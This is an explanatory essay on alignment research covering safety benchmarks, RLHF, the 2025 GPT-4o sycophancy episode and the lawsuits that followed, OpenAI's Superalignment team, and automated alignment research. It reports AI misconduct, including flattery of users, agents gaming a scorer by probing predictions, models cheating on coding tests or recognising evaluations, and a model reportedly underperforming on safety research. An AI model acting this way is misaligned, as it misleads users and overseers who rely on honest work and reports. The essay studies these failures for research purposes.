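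At conferences, reviewers decide what counts as a contribution, and researchers disagree about how reviewing should change. Roytburg and Miller want mixed review panels and some events that require technical and social scientists to write papers together. Jha and colleagues instead recommend separate reviewers and conferences for different meanings of alignment. A reviewer who wants models to follow instructions more reliably may be a poor judge of a paper about preventing an AI takeover. But separate conferences could make it easier for each group to ignore the others. Neither proposal includes evidence on how reviewers have treated such papers.

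### Benchmarks that mostly measure capability

Amodei and colleagues hoped that benchmarks would help researchers make progress on safety. But a benchmark can mislead researchers if a model scores better on it simply by being more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested which benchmarks allow ordinary gains in capability to be presented as progress on safety, the practice that gives the paper its title.

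They took 26 chat models and 12 tests of general knowledge and reasoning. They put the scores in a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled the columns so that all had the same average and spread. They then found the direction along which the models differed most, called the first principal component or PC₁. The capability score of model i is:

capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

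This capability score is a weighted sum of each model's test results, and it captured about 71% of the variation between models. Finally, they compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What people use it to measure | Correlation with capability |
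|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Oversight, using questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Oversight, using graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
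| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinions | −66.8% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, the five benchmarks at the top of the table are hard to distinguish from capability tests. Two of them test scalable oversight, one of the five problems in the 2016 paper. The tests of social bias were mostly less correlated with capability, although critics of the technical framing often complain that safety research neglects such harms. More capable models were worse at resisting the user's opinions, so a company could not have solved that problem just by building a more capable model.

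How closely a safety score tracks capability can depend more on the measure than on the subject. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two standard ways on the same test, and the correlation with accuracy was 20.1% for one and 95.5% for the other. Companies have also ignored warnings from a benchmark's creators. In the bias test BBQ, half of the questions have clear answers and serve only as a comparison for the ambiguous half. Google DeepMind used the clear half as a measure of safety, although its correlation with capability was 76.8%.

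A benchmark can be useful for safety even if its correlation is high. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is safer to ask about medicine, whatever the reason. But a buyer or regulator cannot tell from the score whether the developer did any safety work beyond training a stronger model. A benchmark with a low correlation is not necessarily good, since it could measure nothing of interest. Ren and colleagues used models that were current in 2024, such as Llama-3 70B, so later models might give different figures. They recommend that the creators of new safety benchmarks publish this correlation along with the test.

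### Whether technical work would have grown anyway

A sceptic could argue that technical work grew because people could test it, publish it and get paid for it, rather than because of the framing. Companies wanted more useful chatbots, so they had a commercial reason to pay for alignment training. The timing also favours this explanation. In Silva's data, safety's share of papers rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%. That was about eight years after *Concrete Problems* and soon after ChatGPT made language models famous and gave researchers a great deal to experiment on.

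The subjects that grew are also not quite those the paper proposed. Interpretability and red-teaming made up 54% of Silva's safety papers. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues had listed the corresponding subjects, transparency and security, as related problems outside their five. Scalable oversight, one of the five, accounted for only 5%. If the paper had set the agenda simply by naming topics, its own topics would probably have made up a larger share.

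But ease of testing cannot fully explain safety's faster growth. Researchers can also measure fairness automatically, as the literature on risk scores shows, and most of the ethics papers Silva counted used automated measurements. Yet ethics hardly grew as a share of papers, while safety's share rose thirteenfold. Public attention to catastrophic risk from 2023 and companies' willingness to hire safety researchers may also have contributed, but Silva's count cannot separate these possible causes.

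The two explanations also overlap, because Amodei and colleagues chose their problems partly because they were ready for experiments. Their lasting influence was probably the idea that a safety problem is something a researcher can demonstrate and measure in a model, more than the five headings. Their list of related problems included transparency, security and policy. Transparency and security fitted that idea easily, and later researchers brought both into safety. Policy fitted it much less well and hardly appears among the conference papers.

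Research on human values offers another example. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values. The papers instead rely heavily on preferences, such as which of two answers a person likes better. Preferences are convenient because they turn a question about values into data that can train a model. But Smart and colleagues sampled papers that cite four well-known works, all closely connected with training from human feedback. That method was bound to find a lot of research on preferences, so the result describes one influential line of work better than the field as a whole.

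### Attempts to widen the agenda

Some safety researchers tried to bring in other disciplines early on. In 2019 Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They wanted experiments on how well people can judge arguments from AI systems, with human participants playing the part of the AI systems. Such experiments would change who does safety research, but their purpose was still to make a training method work. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues widened the subject matter in 2022 to include the monitoring of systems and their effects on the wider world.

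More recent efforts have created institutions. IASEAI, an association for which Roytburg and Miller wrote, aims to bring safety and ethics together, though they observe that its call for papers still tends to put the two in separate tracks. They propose joint benchmarks that would require a model to resist attacks and treat groups fairly at the same time. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a £15 million Alignment Project, so governments can now influence the agenda through their own calls for research. A fellowship from Black in AI Safety & Ethics supported Silva's study of whether safety research deals with harm to Black people.

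Silva found that only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Of the 254 safety and ethics papers that focus on race, only three describe racial harm in the language of safety. Several of the others examine safety methods, including filters for toxic language and alignment training, and find that these methods harm some users, especially speakers of African American English. These harms are negative side effects in the terms of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), but the papers present them as ethics findings.

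## Training on human feedback and ChatGPT's flattery in 2025

The technical framing's best-known success is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. The method helped OpenAI turn a program that only continued the text it was given into ChatGPT. In April 2025 it also helped produce a version of ChatGPT that flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

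### How the method works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. That alone doesn't make it an assistant, because it may respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they like better.

RLHF begins with those choices. Raters see a request with two or more possible answers and rank them. Developers then fit a second model, called the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. A standard formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

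P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gaps matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because otherwise the language model may find strange text that happens to score well. The quantity it learns to maximise is then:

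r(answer) − β × ln(new probability of the answer / old probability)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Under the formula, a mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over a frank one 60% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.4. Suppose also that the model gave the two answers equally often before this training and that β is 0.1. The optimum multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.4/0.1), or about 55, so the model would flatter about 98% of the time. Real training does not reach the optimum exactly, but it pushes the model toward it.

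### InstructGPT and what came after

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons to train agents in computer games and simulated robots. They used about 900 comparisons to teach one simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in code. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024), a critical study of the method, reports that people had to judge less than 1% of the agents' behaviour.

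OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT used the method to train a language model to follow a wide range of instructions. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers. Raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The extra training for the largest version took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

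But InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias, and it lost some accuracy on reading comprehension and translation. The paper called this loss an "alignment tax", a term for the extra expense, delay or lost performance of making a system safe. OpenAI reduced the loss by mixing some ordinary text prediction back into the training.

Those models are long obsolete, and developers have since added to the method. They can replace many of the human raters with a language model that follows written instructions. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an estimate that this costs a tenth as much, though the AI rater can make up facts too. Direct preference optimisation leaves out the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, but as Smart and colleagues point out, it still depends on preference data. For mathematics and programming, developers can also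 reward answers that a computer has verified as correct.

By 2025 OpenAI was combining many such signals, and someone had to decide how much each one counted. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave.

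### The update that flattered users

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It praised users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

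OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin". Willison (2025) preferred the second, published on 2 May, and compared it to a good engineering report on a service failure.

The second account describes the technical causes. OpenAI had made several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the problem worse in some cases.

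An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 2 points and a flattering answer 1, while the users' signal gives the frank answer 0 and the flattering answer 1.5. The frank answer wins by 2 to 1.75 if the users' signal counts half, but the flattering answer wins by 2.5 to 2 if it counts in full. A change in weight can therefore favor flattery without anyone deciding that the model should flatter people. OpenAI did not publish the real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

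The organisational causes lie in how the company checked the result. It had four kinds of test before release.

| Check | What it covered | What happened with the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality | Results generally looked good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide | No test tracked flattery |
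| Hands-on trials by experienced staff | How the model felt to use | Some testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Trial with a small share of users | Ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable numbers and released the update because users in the trial had reacted well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The testers had given only a weak warning, since they complained about tone and style and did not mention flattery by name. The user trial, however, was weaker evidence than it looked. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn, so a model that had learned to please people would be likely to pass.

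OpenAI also had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots and how models mirror their users, but it had not made that work part of the release process. Better measurement could have exposed the flattery, but someone first had to require the test and decide that a bad result would stop a release.

Both accounts use "we" without naming the person or committee who approved the update. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the people who judged its safety also had to meet growth targets, or whether anyone who objected could have delayed it.

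### What OpenAI changed and what later tests found

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release even when user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on trials, let some volunteers try models earlier and announce even small updates. These are mostly institutional changes, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has kept its promises.

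OpenAI also changed the training for GPT-5, released in August 2025, by scoring answers for sycophancy and using the scores as a further reward signal. In the company's own test, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. So the training method that had encouraged flattery could also reduce it once OpenAI decided to measure it.

The commercial pressure remained. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but restored the older model for paying customers within days because so many users protested. Some of those users missed the warmth that critics had found excessive.

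Studies outside OpenAI suggest that the problem extends beyond one update. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In the group's experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the flattering answers as better. If raters react this way, collecting more of their ratings won't remove the bias toward flattery.

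A *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, which PPC Land describes, found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That figure is harder to interpret because "yes" is often the right answer and users had chosen to share these conversations. The study of "safetywashing" had already given developers reason to doubt that flattery would disappear as models improved.

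### The states' lawsuits

Fortune (2025) reported that seven lawsuits in California in November 2025 claimed ChatGPT had driven users, including some with no earlier mental health problems, to suicide and harmful delusions. In December, a large group of state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" answers. Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office, linked such answers to poisonings and hospital stays for psychosis. According to California Insider, the attorneys general told companies to test for these answers before release and to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety".

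Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Its attorney general's office alleged that the company had put speed and commercial gain ahead of safety and ignored repeated warnings. The same month, New York's attorney general demanded records from OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, reports that the demand covered sycophancy as well as advertising and methods of keeping users engaged.

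On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. They say the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. Arizona also claims that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents what they had told the chatbot (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa also accuses OpenAI of failing to warn users or restrict use by minors (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

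No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The flattering update was in use for only a few days, so it cannot explain all the harms in the complaints. The states claim deliberate design, while OpenAI described the flattery in April 2025 as an unintended result of rewarding what users liked. A company could be responsible in either case, but for different reasons.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, but admitted that no system is perfect. It wants rules that cover the whole industry. Levy also reports OpenAI's figures on teenagers, which show that nearly nine in ten of those who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information or practical tasks, and that average use is under 15 minutes a day. These figures are little help in understanding the few who talk to it for hours during a crisis.

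The suits rest mainly on consumer protection law. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) explains that they may therefore depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product. This gives companies a reason to be accurate in public, but it may also make them less frank about mistakes. PPC Land notes that Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's April 2025 statement about GPT-4o against the company.

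The states want penalties and changes to ChatGPT. Some of their demands would also restrict self-improving AI models unless the models' alignment with human values can be demonstrated, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A judge who granted this would have to decide what counts as demonstrating alignment, though researchers have not agreed on what alignment means.

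### Helpful, honest and harmless

Researchers at Anthropic proposed in 2021 that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and many developers adopted these aims for RLHF. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that the three aims are vague and conflict with one another. Helping with every request would mean helping with harmful ones, but a model that avoided every risk might refuse to explain how to "kill" a process on Linux, which only means stopping a program.

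InstructGPT's developers had faced the same conflict. They told raters to prioritize helpfulness when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The resulting model was less toxic than GPT-3 when users asked for respectful answers, but more toxic when they asked for toxic ones.

The critics also find problems within each aim. Raters who must choose the less harmful of two answers will pick one even when both are harmful. A model can learn to say "I'm not sure" because raters like modest language, although the phrase is unrelated to how often the model is right. Raters also cannot reward the truth if they cannot check it.

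Engineering can address some of this. Developers can test how well calibrated a model is, and they can train it to decline one part of a request while answering the rest. No one has shown that the three aims must conflict in the way Chouldechova showed for measures of fairness. Doctors also have to balance honesty against kindness, and this doesn't make medicine impossible. But a reward model has to reduce all these considerations to one number, so its developers must decide how much risk to accept in exchange for more help. OpenAI unintentionally changed that balance in April 2025.

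The ratings also leave open whose preferences count. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues quote Anthropic researchers who mostly let their raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The InstructGPT contractors, who were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, agreed about 73% of the time. The formula for the reward model treats such disagreement as uncertainty. When 60% of raters choose answer A over answer B, it assigns the same gap of 0.4 between the two answers' rewards whether every rater is wavering or two groups firmly disagree. Training then gives both groups the majority's answer, and collecting more ratings would only measure the 60% more precisely.

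Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues accept that RLHF has improved language models, but call it "woefully insufficient" for safety. They prefer system safety, a branch of engineering that examines how people will use a machine, whom it affects and which institutions surround it. Nancy Leveson, who pioneered the field, warned of a "curse of flexibility", meaning that software can do so many things that nobody can say exactly what it should and should not do. ChatGPT is a good example, since OpenAI admitted after the GPT-4o episode that people had begun asking it for deeply personal advice, which had not been a main focus of its safety work.

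### Alignment work as product development

Jessica Dai's criticism is more political. In a passage that Smart and colleagues quote, she argues that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise", which does little about long-term harms. Because companies sell the models that this work improves, they have good reason to study how to make a chatbot pleasant and obedient, and less reason to study dangers that no customer has complained about.

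The GPT-4o update supports part of this. A thumbs-up is both a human judgement used in training and a measure of customer satisfaction, and OpenAI let it influence the training and the decision to release. OpenAI then withdrew the model even though trial users had liked it, which counts against the strongest version of Dai's claim. This is only modest counterevidence, because by then the flattery was causing public embarrassment.

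She also draws too sharp a contrast between products and long-term harms. RLHF gave developers a way to train for goals they could not write down, which any plan for controlling more capable systems is likely to need. Using the method in a product also exposed it to hundreds of millions of people, who within days found a fault that OpenAI's own tests had missed. A laboratory study might have found the fault more safely, but probably not at that scale.

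The commercial motive also explains why the method spread so fast. RLHF cost little compared with training a larger model, and it made the product better, so companies adopted it without being legally required to. In Weinberg's terms this was a successful technological fix, because it reduced made-up and irrelevant answers while everyone kept pursuing their own interests. It works least well where customers like something that harms them, because a company then has to accept lower ratings, and perhaps lower sales, to make its model better.

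## OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI predicted that training AI models on human feedback would fail for superintelligence, because people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. It started a team called Superalignment to find a better method, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI framed the team's goal as a technical one, which was to solve the "core technical challenges" of aligning superintelligence within four years, though it admitted it might not succeed.

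### What OpenAI announced

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) calls the task "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and invites successful machine-learning researchers to join even if they have never worked on alignment. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike calling the pledge of computing power "the largest investment in alignment ever made".

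OpenAI listed "new institutions for governance" alongside alignment as something the world would need, so it did not claim that techniques would be enough. It was consulting experts from other disciplines on "related sociotechnical problems", and it left bias, misuse, overreliance and economic disruption to its existing teams. That gave the new team the narrow question of how to make systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. Like Christiano's definition of alignment, this question takes for granted whose intent that is.

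OpenAI's standard of success required more than a good benchmark score. In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that solving the problem included convincing the machine-learning and safety communities that it had been solved.

### An AI researcher to do the rest

The team planned to leave the work of aligning a superintelligence to AI systems. It wanted to build one about as good at alignment research as a person, run a great many copies, and have them work out how to align their successors. To trust the first such system, the team would need a way to train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, partly by having other AI systems help with the judging. The team would then search the system's behaviour and internal workings for problems. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models and check that its methods caught them.

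Leike explained the plan soon afterwards in Filan's podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, saying he wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. The same number of people could then get up to 100 times as much done if they had to do only 1% of the work, or up to 1,000 times as much if they had to do only 0.1%. Each generation of automated researchers would align a slightly more capable one. Leike expected the eventual solution to look quite different from current methods and hoped it might include formal proofs.

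The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that an AI capable of original alignment research has to be creative, plan towards a goal and understand how AI systems go wrong. Such a system might already be dangerous, and if the team could align it, he asked, what problems would be left for it to solve? Leike answered that nobody knows in which order models acquire these skills. His team could measure how well a model lies, or how well it could copy itself out of the company's computers, and compare that with how useful it was for research. He also thought the system could work on small, separate tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment, without having long-term goals of its own. Filan doubted that anyone could choose the next experiment well without the larger goal in mind.

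Leike also made an economic argument. Companies are reluctant to accept the alignment tax, the capability lost in making a system safer, because a less capable chatbot loses customers. A research system used inside the company doesn't have to attract customers, so its makers could accept a good deal of inefficiency in return for being able to trust it.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

The team's main experiment dealt with supervision. Nobody can yet test how well people supervise superhuman systems, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small model in the place of the human:

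1. They trained a small model on correct answers. This was the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and they trained a large model (the student) on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Its score was the ceiling.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

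PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60, the student scores 72 and the ceiling is 80, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that copied all its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would also score 60 and have a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues hoped for better because a large model has already learned much from its training data, so the weak labels may only need to show which task to do.

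The students were models from the GPT-4 family, and most of the supervisors were far smaller.

| Task | PGR when trained directly on the weak labels | PGR with the best extra technique |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | About half, for GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Higher, especially for larger students |
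| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | 10 to 20 points more |

On the language tests, the researchers rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. In chess, they used a chain of models, each supervising a somewhat larger one, so that no single step was too big. For the ChatGPT task, they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without the human preferences. None of these techniques worked on every task.

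The results were worst for predicting people's preferences, the task that matters most for RLHF because it is the reward model's job. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. But the student models nearly always outperformed their supervisors, which was not guaranteed.

A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), traces the limits mainly to the quality of the weak model and to the training objective. It also warns against training the strong model for too long, because the strong model then learns the weak model's errors. Burns and colleagues had seen this when the gap between the models was large.

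The team also gave two reasons why its results might be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so imitating human mistakes may be easier for them than imitating a small model's mistakes was for GPT-4. GPT-4 had also been trained on plenty of human writing about the kinds of questions in the tests, whereas a superhuman model's most important knowledge may never have appeared in any text.

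Calculating performance gap recovered (PGR) requires correct answers to set the ceiling, and nobody will have those answers for tasks that people cannot judge. Researchers can use PGR to develop a method, but they will have to trust the method on tasks where they cannot calculate PGR.

### The missing computing power

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in mid-May 2024, ten months after the announcement. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI broke up the team of about 25 and moved its members to other research groups.

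Four days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) appeared in Fortune, based on interviews with half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They all said that the team never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budgets, and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions.

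Five of the sources thought the team's chip shortage had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the staff forced his return. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source thought the shortage had existed from the beginning.

*Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a 2026 New Yorker article about Altman, says the Superalignment team actually received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's computing power, often on its oldest hardware. Farrow and Marantz, who wrote the article, discuss it in Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*.

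OpenAI had never defined the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said the team did not know whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% for three years and nearly everything in the fourth. The New Yorker's figure matches the last and least generous of these readings. OpenAI could therefore have said it was on schedule, although the team would have had to wait until mid-2026 for most of its chips.

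### Whether the framing was at fault

The team's failure is weak evidence about whether researchers can align a superintelligence, because the team got neither the four years nor the computing power it had planned on. Its loss of those resources also doesn't show that alignment is a political problem rather than a technical one.

But OpenAI could use every chip it gave to Superalignment to train or run a product instead, whereas a cancer laboratory's sponsor does not usually have a more profitable use for the laboratory's equipment. Keeping the promise therefore became more expensive as OpenAI's products became more popular. Leike had argued that an in-house research system could be inefficient because it did not have to compete in the market, but his team still had to compete with OpenAI's own products for chips.

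Like Kentucky's bail recommendations, OpenAI's 20% compute promise had no enforcement behind it, and nobody outside the company could check whether it was kept. OpenAI could have stated the amount in chip-hours, published the team's usage each quarter and let someone independent rule on refused requests, none of which needs a scientific breakthrough. The company wrote about new institutions for governing superintelligence but proposed none for its own budget.

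There may also have been a real scientific disagreement. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and set out an approach based more on testing models then in development and less on theories about future ones. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, considered whether safety researchers might do better inside the main research group than apart from it, but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Either view could justify reorganising the team, but neither could justify withholding chips from it for ten months beforehand. Altman gave The New Yorker a more personal reason why safety researchers had left. He said "my vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

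The Superalignment episode counts against the version of the technical framing in which a company only needs to hire good researchers, but not against the narrower claim that the remaining problem is one for research. The training pauses and reviews that OpenAI introduced in 2026 raise the same question of who makes the company keep its commitments.

### AI systems that do alignment research

Work on the plan continued after the team ended. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who both co-wrote the 2023 paper, moved to Anthropic. In April 2026, they and their colleagues published a test of automated research on the weak-to-strong problem.

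In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a supervisor model with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the kind of task on which the 2023 methods had done worst. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. The agents worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

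Most of their ideas were simple enough for the researchers to follow. One method, which scored 0.75, used the student's internal representations of the training examples to find similar ones. It then trained the student on the half of the examples whose weak labels best matched those of similar examples, on the theory that a label that doesn't match is probably a mistake.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but a second one failed on programming. The researchers tried one of the agents' other leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's real training system. The score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect they applied the method badly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the model's own judgements.

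The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They had no access to the correct answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score. Some therefore worked out the right answer by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so they could ignore the weak supervisor. Wen and colleagues had chosen the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to cheat on, but unlimited submissions still somewhat inflate the 0.97 figure. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty in alignment research is shifting from having ideas to designing tests that agents cannot game.

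A second Anthropic study, in August 2026, examined ten familiar faults instead of this puzzle, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get round a model's safety training. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods for small models. Each fault had three to five benchmarks. The researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of these figures. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would get √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%, rather than the 50% an ordinary average would give. This discouraged methods that fixed one test and neglected the others.

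The best methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a task's scoring) of the gap. All ten also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. They beat the proposals of 28 experienced researchers on the seven faults for which people had submitted ideas. That comparison favours the agents, because their figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Each person had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing it fail. Monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts.

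In the experiment closest to OpenAI's old plan, a weaker model helped align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet's best attempt used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus that Anthropic released.

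Both studies used problems whose results could be scored. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to research that people find hard to judge, and the web version has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They also note that some faults have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to test, and cite Anthropic's 2026 incidents. The plan also assumes that the AI researcher does its best. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #194* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

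### Leike and Hubinger on what remains

Leike has become more optimistic since leaving OpenAI. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) argues that the problem increasingly looks solvable. Early in 2025 he was nervous, because models trained heavily by reinforcement learning lied and cheated on programming tests. Anthropic then began measuring such behaviour with an AI auditor that tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and a second AI that judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved markedly between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. Some models can tell when they are being tested, which could make the scores misleading. But when Anthropic removed training data that had encouraged this awareness in Claude Opus 4.5, the model also misbehaved less.

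Leike accepts that aligning a superintelligence is an unsolved problem, but he thinks people do not have to solve it directly. They need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they have reason to trust. They can check such a model because they understand the work. If people could eventually find the solution, he argues, the model could too.

His colleague Evan Hubinger had reached a gloomier conclusion shortly before, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Hubinger agrees that current models are mostly well aligned, but thinks developers have met only the easy versions of the problem. People can still read what a model did and see whether it was wrong. The misaligned models found so far were also easy to catch, often because they wrote their bad intentions into their reasoning.

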